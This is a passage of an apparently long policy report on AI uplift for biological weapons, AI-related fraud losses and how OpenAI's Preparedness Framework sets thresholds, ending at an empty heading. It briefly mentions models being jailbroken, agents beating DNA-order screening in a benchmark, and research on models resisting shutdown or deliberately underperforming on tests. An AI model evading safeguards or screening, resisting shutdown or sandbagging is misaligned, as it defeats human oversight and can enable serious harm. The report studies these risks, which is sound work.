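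The White House warned in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 that AI could give malicious actors new ways to make harmful pathogens. Raj Panjabi, formerly the White House's top biosecurity official, argues that voluntary safeguards are not enough and that governments need clear triggers for action before a crisis (Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official*). Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, called with co-authors in 2024 for federal oversight of the most concerning biological AI models. Technology leaders also warned Congress in June 2026, according to Williams (2026), in *Tech Leaders Say AI-Created Bioweapons Are Getting Too Easy To Make*.

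Chemical weapons get much less attention than biological ones in these statements. The human trials described below cover only biology, and their results may not apply to chemistry, which requires different skills and materials.

### Novices with known weapons, experts with new ones

The warnings combine two fears. One is that AI could let a novice make a weapon that states or scientists already know how to make. The other is that AI could help trained scientists create something new, such as a more dangerous form of an existing pathogen. McCallum mentioned both together, but Anthropic's risk report analyses "non-novel" weapons as a separate threat.

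The fear about novices is that AI could replace some of the training needed to make a known biological weapon. Very few people have that training now, so the group able to try could become much larger. Trained scientists already have the skills and often a laboratory, so the concern about them is that AI could make dangerous research faster or take it further, which a trial with beginners cannot test.

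Biological AI tools, such as programs that design proteins, are separate from chatbots. They matter more to the fear about experts because they usually need a skilled user. Bengio and colleagues report that 23% of the high-performing tools have potential for misuse. An AI agent might operate such a tool for someone who could not use it alone, in which case the tools would also matter to the fear about novices. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, the frontier developers' industry body, warns that combining the two may create capabilities that evaluators would miss if they tested the agent and the tool separately.

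The closest thing to evidence from real use also concerns trained scientists. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases in which researchers in countries that Anthropic does not serve used its Claude models for work that could support either medicine or weapons. One project was to take place at a military research institute. Anthropic banned the accounts it found but does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm.

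The amount of help varied between cases. Anthropic's filters confined one researcher to its weakest models, and the company judged that those models gave mostly clerical help. In another case, a newer model drafted a complete grant application in about an hour. Anthropic had built the filters to stop novices from making known weapons, so they did little to hinder two projects in which experts were working on new compounds.

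Some outside experts found the cases more alarming than the company did. Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official who reviewed the findings before publication, called them "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using advanced models (Volz, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*). The published evidence does not establish that the users were developing weapons. Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, told Volz that the company did not know whether the military institute's research was meant for a weapon. When Anthropic examined 30 days of use linked to institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

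### What tests and written plans can show

Knowledge tests provide the evidence that is easiest to gather. The Virology Capabilities Test consists of specialised questions about problems in laboratory work. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that the leading model answered 43.8% correctly, compared with 22.1% for virologists in their own areas of expertise. Such a test measures how well a model answers well-formed questions. Experts write these questions in technical language, but a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong.

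Other tests give an AI agent a job to finish. *ABC-Bench* (2026) sets tasks that need both biology and software skills, and leading models matched or exceeded human experts on them. In a laboratory check, an OpenAI model from 2025 wrote a procedure and ran it on a robot, which assembled DNA. This was a single success, and it required equipment most people do not have. The benchmark also excludes cases in which a model refused to help, so a user who faces working safeguards may get less help than the scores suggest.

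*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports an uplift study, which compared novices with and without AI on tasks done entirely at a computer. Ten people without a science background worked through sets of questions over two months, sometimes with AI and sometimes with only the internet. Another 47, who had science or engineering backgrounds and could program, typically completed one longer task each, either with AI or with only the internet. The models available to participants dated from the first half of 2025 and included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

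Participants with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). A roughly fourfold rise could be from 5% to 21% correct or from 20% to 83%, so the ratio alone doesn't show how skilled they became. Novices with AI also outscored experts on three of the four task sets with expert scores, but the experts had to work without AI and, on the question sets, had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

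The models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help, so the participants were not getting the best out of them, and users with more practice might get better results. 89.6% of participants also reported little difficulty in obtaining sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

Written-plan studies come a little closer to a real project. Participants write a plan for making a weapon, and a specialist scores it against a list of what a workable plan should contain. In its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI developer Reflection describes a small study of this kind that it ran, comparing novices who used an early version of its Beam model with novices who used Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Fewer of the Beam users' plans scored any points, and their top score was lower, but the difference was not statistically significant.

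The study's baseline was another AI model, so it does not show how much either model helps compared with a search engine. Nobody tested whether the plans would work, and a plan does not show whether its writer has the laboratory skills and equipment needed to carry it out. Reflection says it has begun trials for more capable models in a wet laboratory, where people handle real biological materials.

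### The laboratory trial of 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners do the physical work. Its 153 participants had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant methods. Most were undergraduates, and about half studied a biological subject. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

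The trial ran for eight weeks from June to August 2025, with 39 sessions of four hours each. All participants first received safety training and four hours of instruction in using language models, then worked alone. They had a stocked laboratory and a list of goals, but nobody taught them the methods or told them which supplies to choose. Staff blocked AI tools on the internet group's devices, and the assessors did not know which group a sample came from.

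The AI group could use the models that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI offered in mid-2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. GPT-5 became available only in the last few weeks of the trial. Because the filters were off, the trial's main result is more reassuring about that generation of models than a test of filtered products would have been.

Participants attempted five tasks that together stand in for the work of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence: measuring small volumes of liquid accurately, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus that laboratories use as a routine tool, and measuring genetic material. The main outcome, which the researchers registered in advance, was the share of participants who completed all three of the cell, DNA and virus production tasks.

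| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks (main outcome) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.759 |
| Grew cells successfully, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Grew cells successfully, regular attenders only | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 0.025 |

The P-value is the chance of seeing a result at least this favourable to AI if AI made no difference. Researchers usually call a result significant when its P-value is below 0.05. The P-value for the main outcome was far above 0.05, and slightly more people succeeded without AI than with it. No single task showed a significant difference across all participants.

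Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the AI group did significantly better at growing cells. This result is weaker evidence than the main outcome because it excludes people who dropped out, and because a trial that makes many comparisons will sometimes produce a significant difference by chance. Across all participants, the AI group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

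AI seems to have helped people get started and get further. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the other group completed the step. Using a statistical model, they estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people progress. In a real attempt with no eight-week limit, someone who gets further might eventually finish.

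Participants in both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. Over the weeks, people with AI came to think it had helped them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Those who used the models more were no more successful at growing cells. Models often recommended the wrong materials for the DNA task, and many novices could not tell they were wrong.

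### How much the null result can bear

So few people finished the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to succeed. Specialists and experienced forecasters in a companion survey had predicted 12% and 27%. At the much lower actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

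The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half. The trial's finding of no significant difference does not establish that AI makes no difference.

Hong and colleagues also pooled results from all five tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the outcome they had registered. Still, it is probably the best single summary of how much AI helped these novices. It suggests a modest benefit and makes a very large one unlikely.

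A real weapons project would be harder than the trial. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of carrying one product from start to finish. But the trial may also understate the danger, since a determined person could take longer, practise more with the models or work with others. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. The Frontier Model Forum helped fund the study and had a seat on its advisory board, but the funders had no authority over the design.

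### Is hands-on skill still the bottleneck?

Some experts think that lack of information was never the main obstacle. Laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing, such as how healthy cells look or how to keep a sample clean. It also needs materials and equipment that a chatbot cannot supply. The studies of mid-2025 models fit this view well. They found a fourfold gain in accuracy on computer-based tasks but no clear gain in completing the core laboratory work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* likewise concludes that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work.

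The laboratory trial also produced evidence against that view. Growing cells is a standard example of tacit skill, yet more than half of the internet group managed it with no teacher. Far more people failed the DNA task, partly because models gave them wrong information. Better models could remove that cause of failure without anyone becoming more skilled with their hands. *ABC-Bench* found that AI agents now outperform the median expert at a related design task, although nobody has shown that this would have helped the novices in the trial succeed.

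The other weakness of the reassuring evidence is its age. The models in both large studies were more than a year old by December 2026, and developers had released several generations since. Anthropic says that its 2025 models clearly could not meaningfully help a skilled user with dangerous research, but that it can no longer give the same assurance about its current models.

An invented example shows why people can accept the same evidence and still disagree about the risk. Suppose a project has two planning stages, which a novice passes 30% of the time each, and two hands-on stages, which the novice passes 10% of the time each. The chance of passing all four is 0.09%, or about one in 1,100. If AI raises the pass rate for each planning stage to 90% but doesn't help with the hands-on stages, the chance becomes 0.81%, or about one in 120. People who stress the hands-on bottleneck will point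 out that more than 99% of attempts still fail, while those who fear a catastrophe will reply that each attempt is nine times as likely to succeed.

Which of them has the better argument depends on how many people would try and how much harm one success would do, and the trials measure neither. A pathogen that spreads between people could kill far more of them than any single computer break-in is likely to, which is a good reason to take precautions before a first attack. But the same reasoning can justify almost any restriction if nobody considers its drawbacks. The abilities that worry MI5 also help researchers develop vaccines and drugs, and *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026) argues that AI's defensive uses deserve at least as much attention as its threats.

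The evidence supports taking some precautions now, especially ones that are easy to reverse, and repeating the laboratory trial with current models. A larger trial with easier tasks would be more informative than another that only nine people finish.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Some safeguards do not depend on AI companies. Many laboratories buy DNA from firms that make it to order. Before shipping, these firms can compare each order with known hazardous sequences and check that the customer is a legitimate researcher. This screening applies whichever AI model a customer has used, including an open-weight model whose use no developer can monitor.

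Britain published screening guidance in October 2024 that recommends checking both customers and orders. The guidance is voluntary, EconoTimes reports, though the government says it could still make it mandatory. The US AI Action Plan called for institutions that receive federal research money to buy only from suppliers that screen. Such a rule would give suppliers a commercial reason to screen, but it would not cover private buyers who receive no federal funds.

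Screening is better suited to known weapons than to new ones, because software recognises a hazard most easily when it resembles something already on a list. AI may also make screening easier to evade. In one part of *ABC-Bench*, which tests whether AI agents can get around screening, the agents outperformed the median human expert. This controlled test does not show that a real supplier would have filled the order, but it gives suppliers a reason to test their systems against current models. DNA screening does not cover chemical weapons, since making them does not require DNA.

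For these reasons, biosecurity specialists treat screening as one layer among several. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report on US biosecurity (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), discusses screening together with laboratory regulation as prevention, and has separate chapters on detecting outbreaks, tracing their source and responding to them. Those later layers would also help against a natural epidemic, so governments can justify paying for them without first settling how much AI adds to the risk.

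## Fraud and impersonation: reported losses and what developers do

Fraud is the one AI-enabled threat for which a government has published a national count of reports and losses. In April 2026 the FBI released its first figures on complaints that mention AI. It received 22,364 of them in 2025, with losses of $893 million. The count depends on what victims noticed and chose to report, so it cannot show how much AI added to their losses.

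### Warnings about fake voices, videos and documents

Most of the FBI's warnings concern criminals who pose as someone the victim trusts. In May 2025 the FBI reported that, since April, impersonators had been sending texts and AI-generated voice messages in the names of senior US officials. Many of the targets were current or former officials, and the senders wanted access to their personal accounts. In December the FBI said it had evidence of such impersonation dating back to 2023. The impersonators also asked officials' relatives for wire transfers or copies of personal documents, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *FBI Warns of Increase in AI-Generated Impersonations of Senior U.S. Officials* (2025). Before the 2026 midterm elections the FBI warned that scammers were cloning candidates' voices to collect money and voters' data, according to Markovic's *Scammers clone candidates'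 voices to steal cash and voter data* (2026).

In July 2026 the FBI described AI-generated videos that showed a senior FBI leader urging fraud victims to file complaints on a website that imitated the bureau's real one. Anyone who did so gave personal details to criminals, and the FBI never received the complaint. The bureau tells people to look for distorted hands, odd shadows and delays in speech, but says AI-generated content is often difficult to identify. Its advice to type the real site's address by hand should stay useful for longer, because it works however convincing the video is.

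Financial-crime authorities worry more about criminals using deepfakes (synthetic images, audio or video that imitate real people) to get past identity checks. The US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) issued an alert about this in November 2024, after banks reported more suspected deepfakes. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FinCEN Warns of Criminal Use of Deepfake Technology to Circumvent Controls* (2024) describes how criminals were using forged identity documents, photographs and videos to get into other people's accounts or open fraudulent ones.

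In December 2025, the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, collected later cases from several countries in *Artificial Intelligence and Deepfakes*. In one, criminals staged a video conference with synthetic versions of a company's senior executives and told its finance chief to transfer $25 million. The authorities froze part of the money. In another, a fake news broadcast with well-known presenters promoted shares in a fraudulent firm. Deepfakes also helped the criminals in the second case pass the identity checks on the cryptocurrency wallets that received the proceeds.

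Europol, the European Union's police agency, is most concerned about the scale of AI-enabled fraud. Fraud is the fastest-growing area of organised crime, according to Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026), and generative AI lets gangs outside the EU write personalised messages to people inside it. Some gangs use voice bots to make first contact, so that their human staff speak only to the most likely victims. Europol expects AI agents to raise the threat to "unprecedented levels". It gives no date or probability for that forecast, and the report's fraud chapter does not estimate how many frauds already involve AI.

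### The FBI's first count

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) covers 1,008,597 complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center, with losses of $20.877 billion. AI-related complaints made up 2.2% of the total and 4.3% of the losses. The average loss was about $39,900 per AI-related complaint, compared with $20,699 across all complaints.

The average loss in AI-related complaints is about twice the average for all complaints, mostly because of the kind of fraud involved. Investment scams, which are unusually costly with or without AI, account for 71% of AI-related losses but only 41% of losses overall. The gap is much smaller when investment scams are considered separately. Without them, the average loss is about $14,500 for AI-related complaints and $13,100 for all complaints. Among investment scams alone, the averages are about $145,000 and $118,500.

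The table compares losses for several types of crime.

| Type of crime | All reported losses | AI-related losses | AI-related share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3,047 million | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical support | $2,135 million | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and confidence fraud | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
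| Impersonation of government | $798 million | $7 million | 0.9% |
| Employment fraud | $363 million | $13 million | 3.5% |
| All complaints | $20,877 million | $893 million | 4.3% |

In business email compromise, criminals pose as an executive or supplier to redirect a company's payments. A cloned voice or fake video call seems most useful in this crime, yet only 1% of the reported losses came from complaints that mention AI. The $25 million transfer in the FATF's report is nearly as large as the US total for AI-related business email compromise. "Distress" scams, in which a caller imitates a relative in trouble, cost victims just over $5 million. Either AI impersonation is still a small part of these crimes or most victims do not recognise it, and the FBI's figures do not show which.

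Complainants aged 60 or over lost the most. They filed 14% of the AI-related complaints but reported 39% of the losses, an average of about $112,000 each. The breakdown by type of crime is less complete, covering only about 13,500 of the 22,364 AI-related complaints. The published tables don't show what the rest were about.

### Why the count does not show what AI caused

The FBI labels a complaint "AI Related" if the information in it "contains a reference to artificial intelligence", regardless of what the AI did. The label could cover a scam that used a cloned voice or a fake investment fund that promised to trade with AI but never used any. Some victims may blame AI for a message that a person wrote. The label also covers complaints about harassment and threats of violence, not just fraud.

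Other victims do not realise that AI was used, and the FBI infers from the small AI-related share of investment losses that there are many of them. For that reason the security news site SecureWorld (2026) calls the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling". It would be a floor only if every mention of AI were correct. The true figure is probably higher, because synthetic text is hard to recognise, but the complaints alone do not prove it.

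Even a perfect count of frauds that used AI would not show how much of the loss AI caused, because some victims would have lost the money anyway. Suppose a telephone scam works on 4 people in every 100 when criminals use their own voices, and on 5 in 100 when they clone a relative's voice. All five victims could truthfully report that the caller used AI, but about four would have paid without it. Suppose AI also lets the same gang call 1,000 people instead of 100. The gang would then cheat 50 people instead of four, and AI would be responsible for almost all the harm. Estimating the effect requires knowing how AI changes both the success rate and the number of attempts, which complaint forms don't record.

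The count also cannot show a trend yet, because the FBI did not use the label in earlier years. Others tend to omit these qualifications when they repeat the number. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*, victims lost nearly $893 million "to AI-enabled fraud". It is more accurate to say that people reported losing $893 million in complaints that mentioned AI.

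### The $6.3 billion estimate

*The Scam Economy* (2026), by the consumer advocacy group Consumer Federation of America, estimates losses including those that victims never reported. In a 2017 survey by the US Bureau of Justice Statistics, about 14% of financial fraud victims, or about one in seven, had reported the crime to law enforcement. The group therefore multiplied the FBI's reported losses by 7.1, which raised the total for AI-related crime from $893 million to $6.3 billion and the total for all online crime from $20.9 billion to $148.2 billion.

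The weak step is using the share of victims who report to scale up the amount of money reported lost. People who lose their savings are probably more likely to go to the police than people who lose $50. If 10 of 100 victims lose $100,000 each and the other 90 lose $1,000 each, the total loss is $1.09 million. If 14 of them report, including 8 who lost $100,000, the reported losses are $806,000. Multiplying that by 7.1 gives $5.7 million, more than five times the true amount.

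The estimate could also be too low. The survey covered reports to law enforcement in general, and a victim who tells the local police may never file with the FBI's complaint centre. The Consumer Federation of America calls its multiplier conservative because some studies put the reporting rate at 4% to 5%. A multiplier of 20 to 25 would raise the AI-related figure to between $18 billion and $22 billion, though the same objection about large and small losses would apply.

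A multiplier for under-reporting does not correct for victims who report a fraud without realising that AI was involved, whose losses are already in the FBI's total but not labelled as AI-related. The estimate also assumes that people who suspect AI report at the same rate as everyone else, which nobody has shown. The $6.3 billion is best read as an illustration of how large under-reporting might be. It is part of the $148.2 billion, although the group's press release, *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026), says AI-enabled fraud "added another $6.3 billion".

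### What developers do

Developers' safety frameworks leave out most fraud because they focus on catastrophic harm, so developers act against scammers mainly through their ordinary usage rules. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forbid customers to use their models for fraud or deceptive impersonation. They use filters and account monitoring to find violations, and they ban the accounts responsible.

Some developers also publish reports on the misuse they find. In June 2025 OpenAI described a group, probably based in Cambodia, that had used ChatGPT to write and translate offers of high pay for trivial tasks. Two months later Anthropic described a Telegram bot with more than 10,000 monthly users that offered Anthropic's Claude model, among other tools, to people running romance scams. Such reports can help banks, platforms and other developers recognise the same gangs. But each company chooses which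 cases to publish, and a list of bans does not show how much fraud the bans prevented, because a banned scammer can open a new account or move to another model.

Scam messages are difficult to filter because many look harmless. A translated job offer reads the same whether or not the job exists, and a developer that blocked every request to translate one would mostly block honest recruiters. Patterns across an account, such as hundreds of near-identical offers from different supposed employers, are better evidence of fraud than any single message.

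Developers have a clearer way to control voice cloning, since they can require proof that the speaker agrees. In March 2024, OpenAI announced Voice Engine, a model that could imitate a speaker from a 15-second recording, but gave access only to a small group of partners. They had to obtain the speaker's consent and tell listeners that the voice was synthetic. This kept one capable tool away from most scammers, but smaller companies were already selling similar ones. Consumer Reports, a US product-testing organisation, examined six voice-cloning products in 2025 and found that four had no technical way to confirm the speaker's consent.

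Labels and watermarks are meant to help people recognise synthetic content. Google DeepMind's SynthID hides a signal in images, audio and video that software can detect. OpenAI attaches a record of origin to the images its models generate, though taking a screenshot removes it. These marks could help a bank check a suspicious identity photograph if it has the right detector. They do little for someone who answers a call from a cloned voice, because an ordinary telephone has no detector. A missing mark also does not prove that content is authentic, since criminals can choose a tool that adds none.

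There is no published estimate of how much fraud any of these measures has prevented. Developers could provide some evidence by reporting how many banned scammers return, or how often their filters stop test requests modelled on known scams.

### What banks, telephone companies and platforms can stop

A model developer sees at most the part of a fraud that passes through its model. It usually does not know who receives a message, whether that person replies, or where the money goes. Other companies see those steps regardless of which model the criminal used.

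Banks and cryptocurrency exchanges see the payments, so they can look for signs of fraud that a more convincing deepfake does not hide. The FATF's list of warning signs includes rapid transfers to newly opened accounts, withdrawals immediately after a deposit, and several supposedly unrelated customers sharing one device. Exchanges are especially well placed to spot such signs, because complaints that also mention cryptocurrency account for 74% of the AI-related losses in the FBI's count. For new accounts, the FATF describes combining other proof of identity with "liveness" checks, which test whether a real person is in front of the camera, but it warns that detection techniques can quickly become obsolete.

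Telephone companies and their regulators can act against the equipment behind mass calls and texts. An important example is the SIM box, which holds hundreds of SIM cards and hides where a message comes from. In October 2025 police from several European countries arrested members of a network that ran about 1,200 of these devices with 40,000 SIM cards. Europol says the network's customers had used the service to create more than 49 million online accounts. Stricter rules on bulk sales of SIM cards would make such a service harder to rebuild and would hinder scams written by people as well as by AI.

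Many investment scams find their victims through advertisements that social media platforms can see. Europol argues that banks have a stronger reason to act than platforms do, because a bank that facilitates financial crime can lose its licence, while a platform faces no comparable penalty for failing to report fraudulent advertising. The EU's Digital Services Act allows fines of up to 6% of global turnover for very large platforms, but Europol evidently does not think this is enough. In the United States, the proposed bipartisan SCAM Act would require platforms to verify advertisers.

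Police can also interrupt a fraud while it is under way. In 2025 the FBI's Operation Level Up contacted 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency investment scams, 78% of whom did not yet know they were being scammed. SecureWorld reports that the warnings prevented an estimated $225.8 million in losses, or about $60,000 per person. That figure depends on an assumption about how much more each victim would have paid. Even half that amount would be a substantial saving, and no one had to establish whether the scammers used AI to achieve it.

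### Do developers do enough?

Critics say developers profit from AI tools but have done too little to prevent their misuse. In Consumer Federation of America's *New CFA Report Warns Generative AI Is Supercharging Online Scams* (2025), Ben Winters, the group's director of AI and privacy, accuses technology companies of "failing to appropriately moderate and mitigate" the use of their generative AI tools for fraud. The voice-cloning findings support this complaint well, because companies can feasibly confirm a speaker's consent and some already did. Europol says criminals often use public language models that they have "jailbroken", meaning they have found ways around the safeguards. Stronger safeguards could stop some of that use when the developer hosts the model.

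Developers say they ban the scammers they find and that their models also protect people. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as to carry them out. The estimate counts uses rather than harm. One scammer's message can reach thousands of people, while someone who asks about a suspicious text usually protects only one person. OpenAI also based the estimate on its own data, which outsiders cannot check, and the company can count only the scams it recognises.

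A stronger defence is that criminals can use other models. Europol reports that dark-web markets offer language models without the usual restrictions, and a scammer needs only fluent, friendly text, which cheap models write well. Stricter filters at a few large companies would therefore probably reduce text-based scams only slightly, while blocking some honest users. The case for requiring more of developers is strongest for voice and video tools, because a consent check is a small burden on legitimate customers and the harm from a convincing imitation is easy to foresee. For most other fraud, the same effort would probably save more money if it went into the banks, exchanges and advertising platforms that scammers have to use.

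## How developers' safety frameworks work

Most safety frameworks follow the same steps: choose the risks to track, describe a capability threshold for each, test for it, match safeguards to it, judge the risk that remains, make a decision and publish it. They differ mainly in which risks they cover and how firmly they bind the developer.

### From a feared harm to a decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a good example because it covers every step. OpenAI starts with a threat model, an account of how AI could lead to a particular severe harm. In one, a person with basic technical training uses an AI model to make a known biological weapon. OpenAI then sets a capability threshold by describing the ability that would make this harm meaningfully more likely.

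OpenAI runs automated tests on every model the framework covers and sets in advance the scores that would serve as indirect evidence that a model has reached a threshold of this kind. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, which can ask for slower tests, such as having experts attack the model or running a laboratory study. Testers use the best available tools and a version of the model that rarely refuses to estimate what a determined attacker could get from it. OpenAI treats even this estimate as a lower bound, since people often find ways to get more out of a model after its release.

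The group bases its judgement on all the evidence and does not have to follow the scores. A change in how people can use a model may also call for a new assessment. For example, if OpenAI lets customers retrain an existing model or download its parameters, its earlier conclusions may no longer hold.

Once a model has crossed a threshold, staff list the ways the harm could happen and match each with safeguards. They also decide how to measure each safeguard and how effective it has to be. OpenAI can argue that malicious users cannot get dangerous help from the model, that monitoring will stop them in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. It used to check safeguards by repeating the capability tests on the protected model, but now calls that approach "flawed". A model that refuses a standard test question may still answer a disguised version of it.

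Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are applied. Suppose a filter stops 90 of every 100 dangerous requests and monitoring catches 8 of the other 10 before they lead to harm. Two in 100 then succeed, and many more will if an attacker finds a trick that defeats both safeguards. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has to decide whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but OpenAI sets no numerical threshold for this.

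When OpenAI releases a major model, it promises to publish the scope of its tests, the results for each tracked category and its reasons for the release. For a model above a threshold, it also describes the safeguards. It may shorten or redact this material to protect safety or intellectual property.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI tracks three categories of capability, each with a High and a Critical threshold. The table paraphrases the definitions.

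| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Enables experts to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automates the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
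| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, shown by a superhuman research agent or by progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months |

Under OpenAI's framework, a model at the High level could make existing kinds of severe harm more likely, while one at the Critical level could make a new kind possible. OpenAI promises not to release a High model until it has adequate safeguards. A Critical model also requires safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development at the Critical level until it has specified what safeguards and security would be adequate.

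OpenAI's requirements at the High level vary by category. A model rated High in biology needs protection against misuse before outsiders can use it. A model rated High in cybersecurity also needs safeguards against its own harmful actions before OpenAI uses it widely internally. A model rated High in self-improvement needs only stronger security, such as tighter control over who can access it.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 text, praises its clearer account of how tests and safeguards fit together and its attention to models that might act against their developer's wishes during internal use. But it objects that OpenAI does not state how confident it must be that safeguards work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment," in the critic's words. The objection is strong, because two honest reviewers could reach opposite decisions about the invented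 case above, in which two dangerous requests in 100 succeed, without either breaking a rule.

### Who decides at OpenAI

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group advises the company's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, which makes the decisions. Leadership appoints the group's members and chair, and can reject its advice or decide without its participation. Members serve one-year terms, which leadership can renew.

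The framework has no separate procedure for exceptions, and leadership has little need for one because it can accept any residual risk. The main check on leadership is the board's Safety and Security Committee, which can demand reports and review decisions. The board can reverse those decisions. Employees can report suspected violations and ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information.

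The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a scorecard from a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, recommends that OpenAI end its leaders' power to override the advisory group. It also calls for measurable thresholds that someone outside the company can enforce. Giving the group a binding veto would help if leaders were under commercial pressure to release a model. But those leaders choose the group's members, so a veto would protect the public much better if someone else appointed them.

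### The five tests for tracking a risk

OpenAI tracks a risk in its framework only if the risk passes five tests:

- **Plausible:** OpenAI can identify a path by which frontier AI would cause the severe harm.
- **Measurable:** Tests exist, or OpenAI can build them, that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** The harm would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.
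- **Net new:** Nobody could bring about the same outcome, at the same scale or cost, with existing tools such as those of 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** People would feel the harm at once, or could do nothing feasible to prevent it once it was under way.

OpenAI based these criteria partly on Meta's framework. They are meant to concentrate scarce testing and safeguards on the worst outcomes, and a biological weapon that spreads between people easily meets them. Because the severity test depends on the worst case, OpenAI can track biological weapons even if no AI-enabled attack has been recorded, and leave out crimes that already have thousands of victims.

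Fraud is the clearest omission from OpenAI's framework, under which no level of skill at fraud would by itself require the company to hold back a model. Complaints to the FBI that mention AI account for $893 million in reported losses in 2025, less than half of one percent of $200 billion, the minimum that "hundreds of billions" could mean. Even the Consumer Federation of America's much-disputed estimate for all online crime, $148.2 billion, is below that minimum. Fraud probably also fails the "net new" test, because criminals ran the same scams before they had AI.

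The "measurable" test has a different weakness, which is that some dangers are hardest to measure when they are least understood. OpenAI partly addresses this with "research categories", which it studies without setting full thresholds. These include a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown, to underperform on tests deliberately, and to help with nuclear or radiological weapons. OpenAI moved nuclear risks into this group in 2025, arguing that much of the necessary knowledge is classified and that materials are hard to get. That reasonably explains the lack of good public tests, but it does not reduce the possible harm.

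### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion

OpenAI's original *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) included persuasion among its tracked risks. OpenAI removed persuasion from the list in April 2025 and did not make it a research category. OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse, including covert influence campaigns.

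OpenAI gave two reasons. It believed many persuasion risks need solutions across society, such as standards for recording where an image or video came from, and had supported state legislation on the subject in Florida and California. It also concluded that persuasion does not meet the framework's definition of severe harm.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepts that society has to respond to many kinds of persuasion but denies that this excuses OpenAI from preparing for them. The 2023 version's Critical threshold described content persuasive enough to convince almost anyone to act on a belief. A person with that power could plausibly do enough damage to pass the severity test. OpenAI has a stronger case for everyday political messages, whose effects are usually gradual and hard to measure. But its reasons do not explain why it leaves extreme persuasion out of even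 the research categories, which exist for severe risks that are not ready for full thresholds.

OpenAI has since covered part of the gap in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with Californian and European rules. This framework includes "harmful manipulation", such as election interference, but OpenAI calls its approach to that risk exploratory, sets no detailed tiers for it, and prefers monitoring after release to testing beforehand. The framework also has a much lower severity threshold, which includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. Most fraud would still fall below that threshold because it consists of many separate crimes.

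### What OpenAI has changed since August 2026

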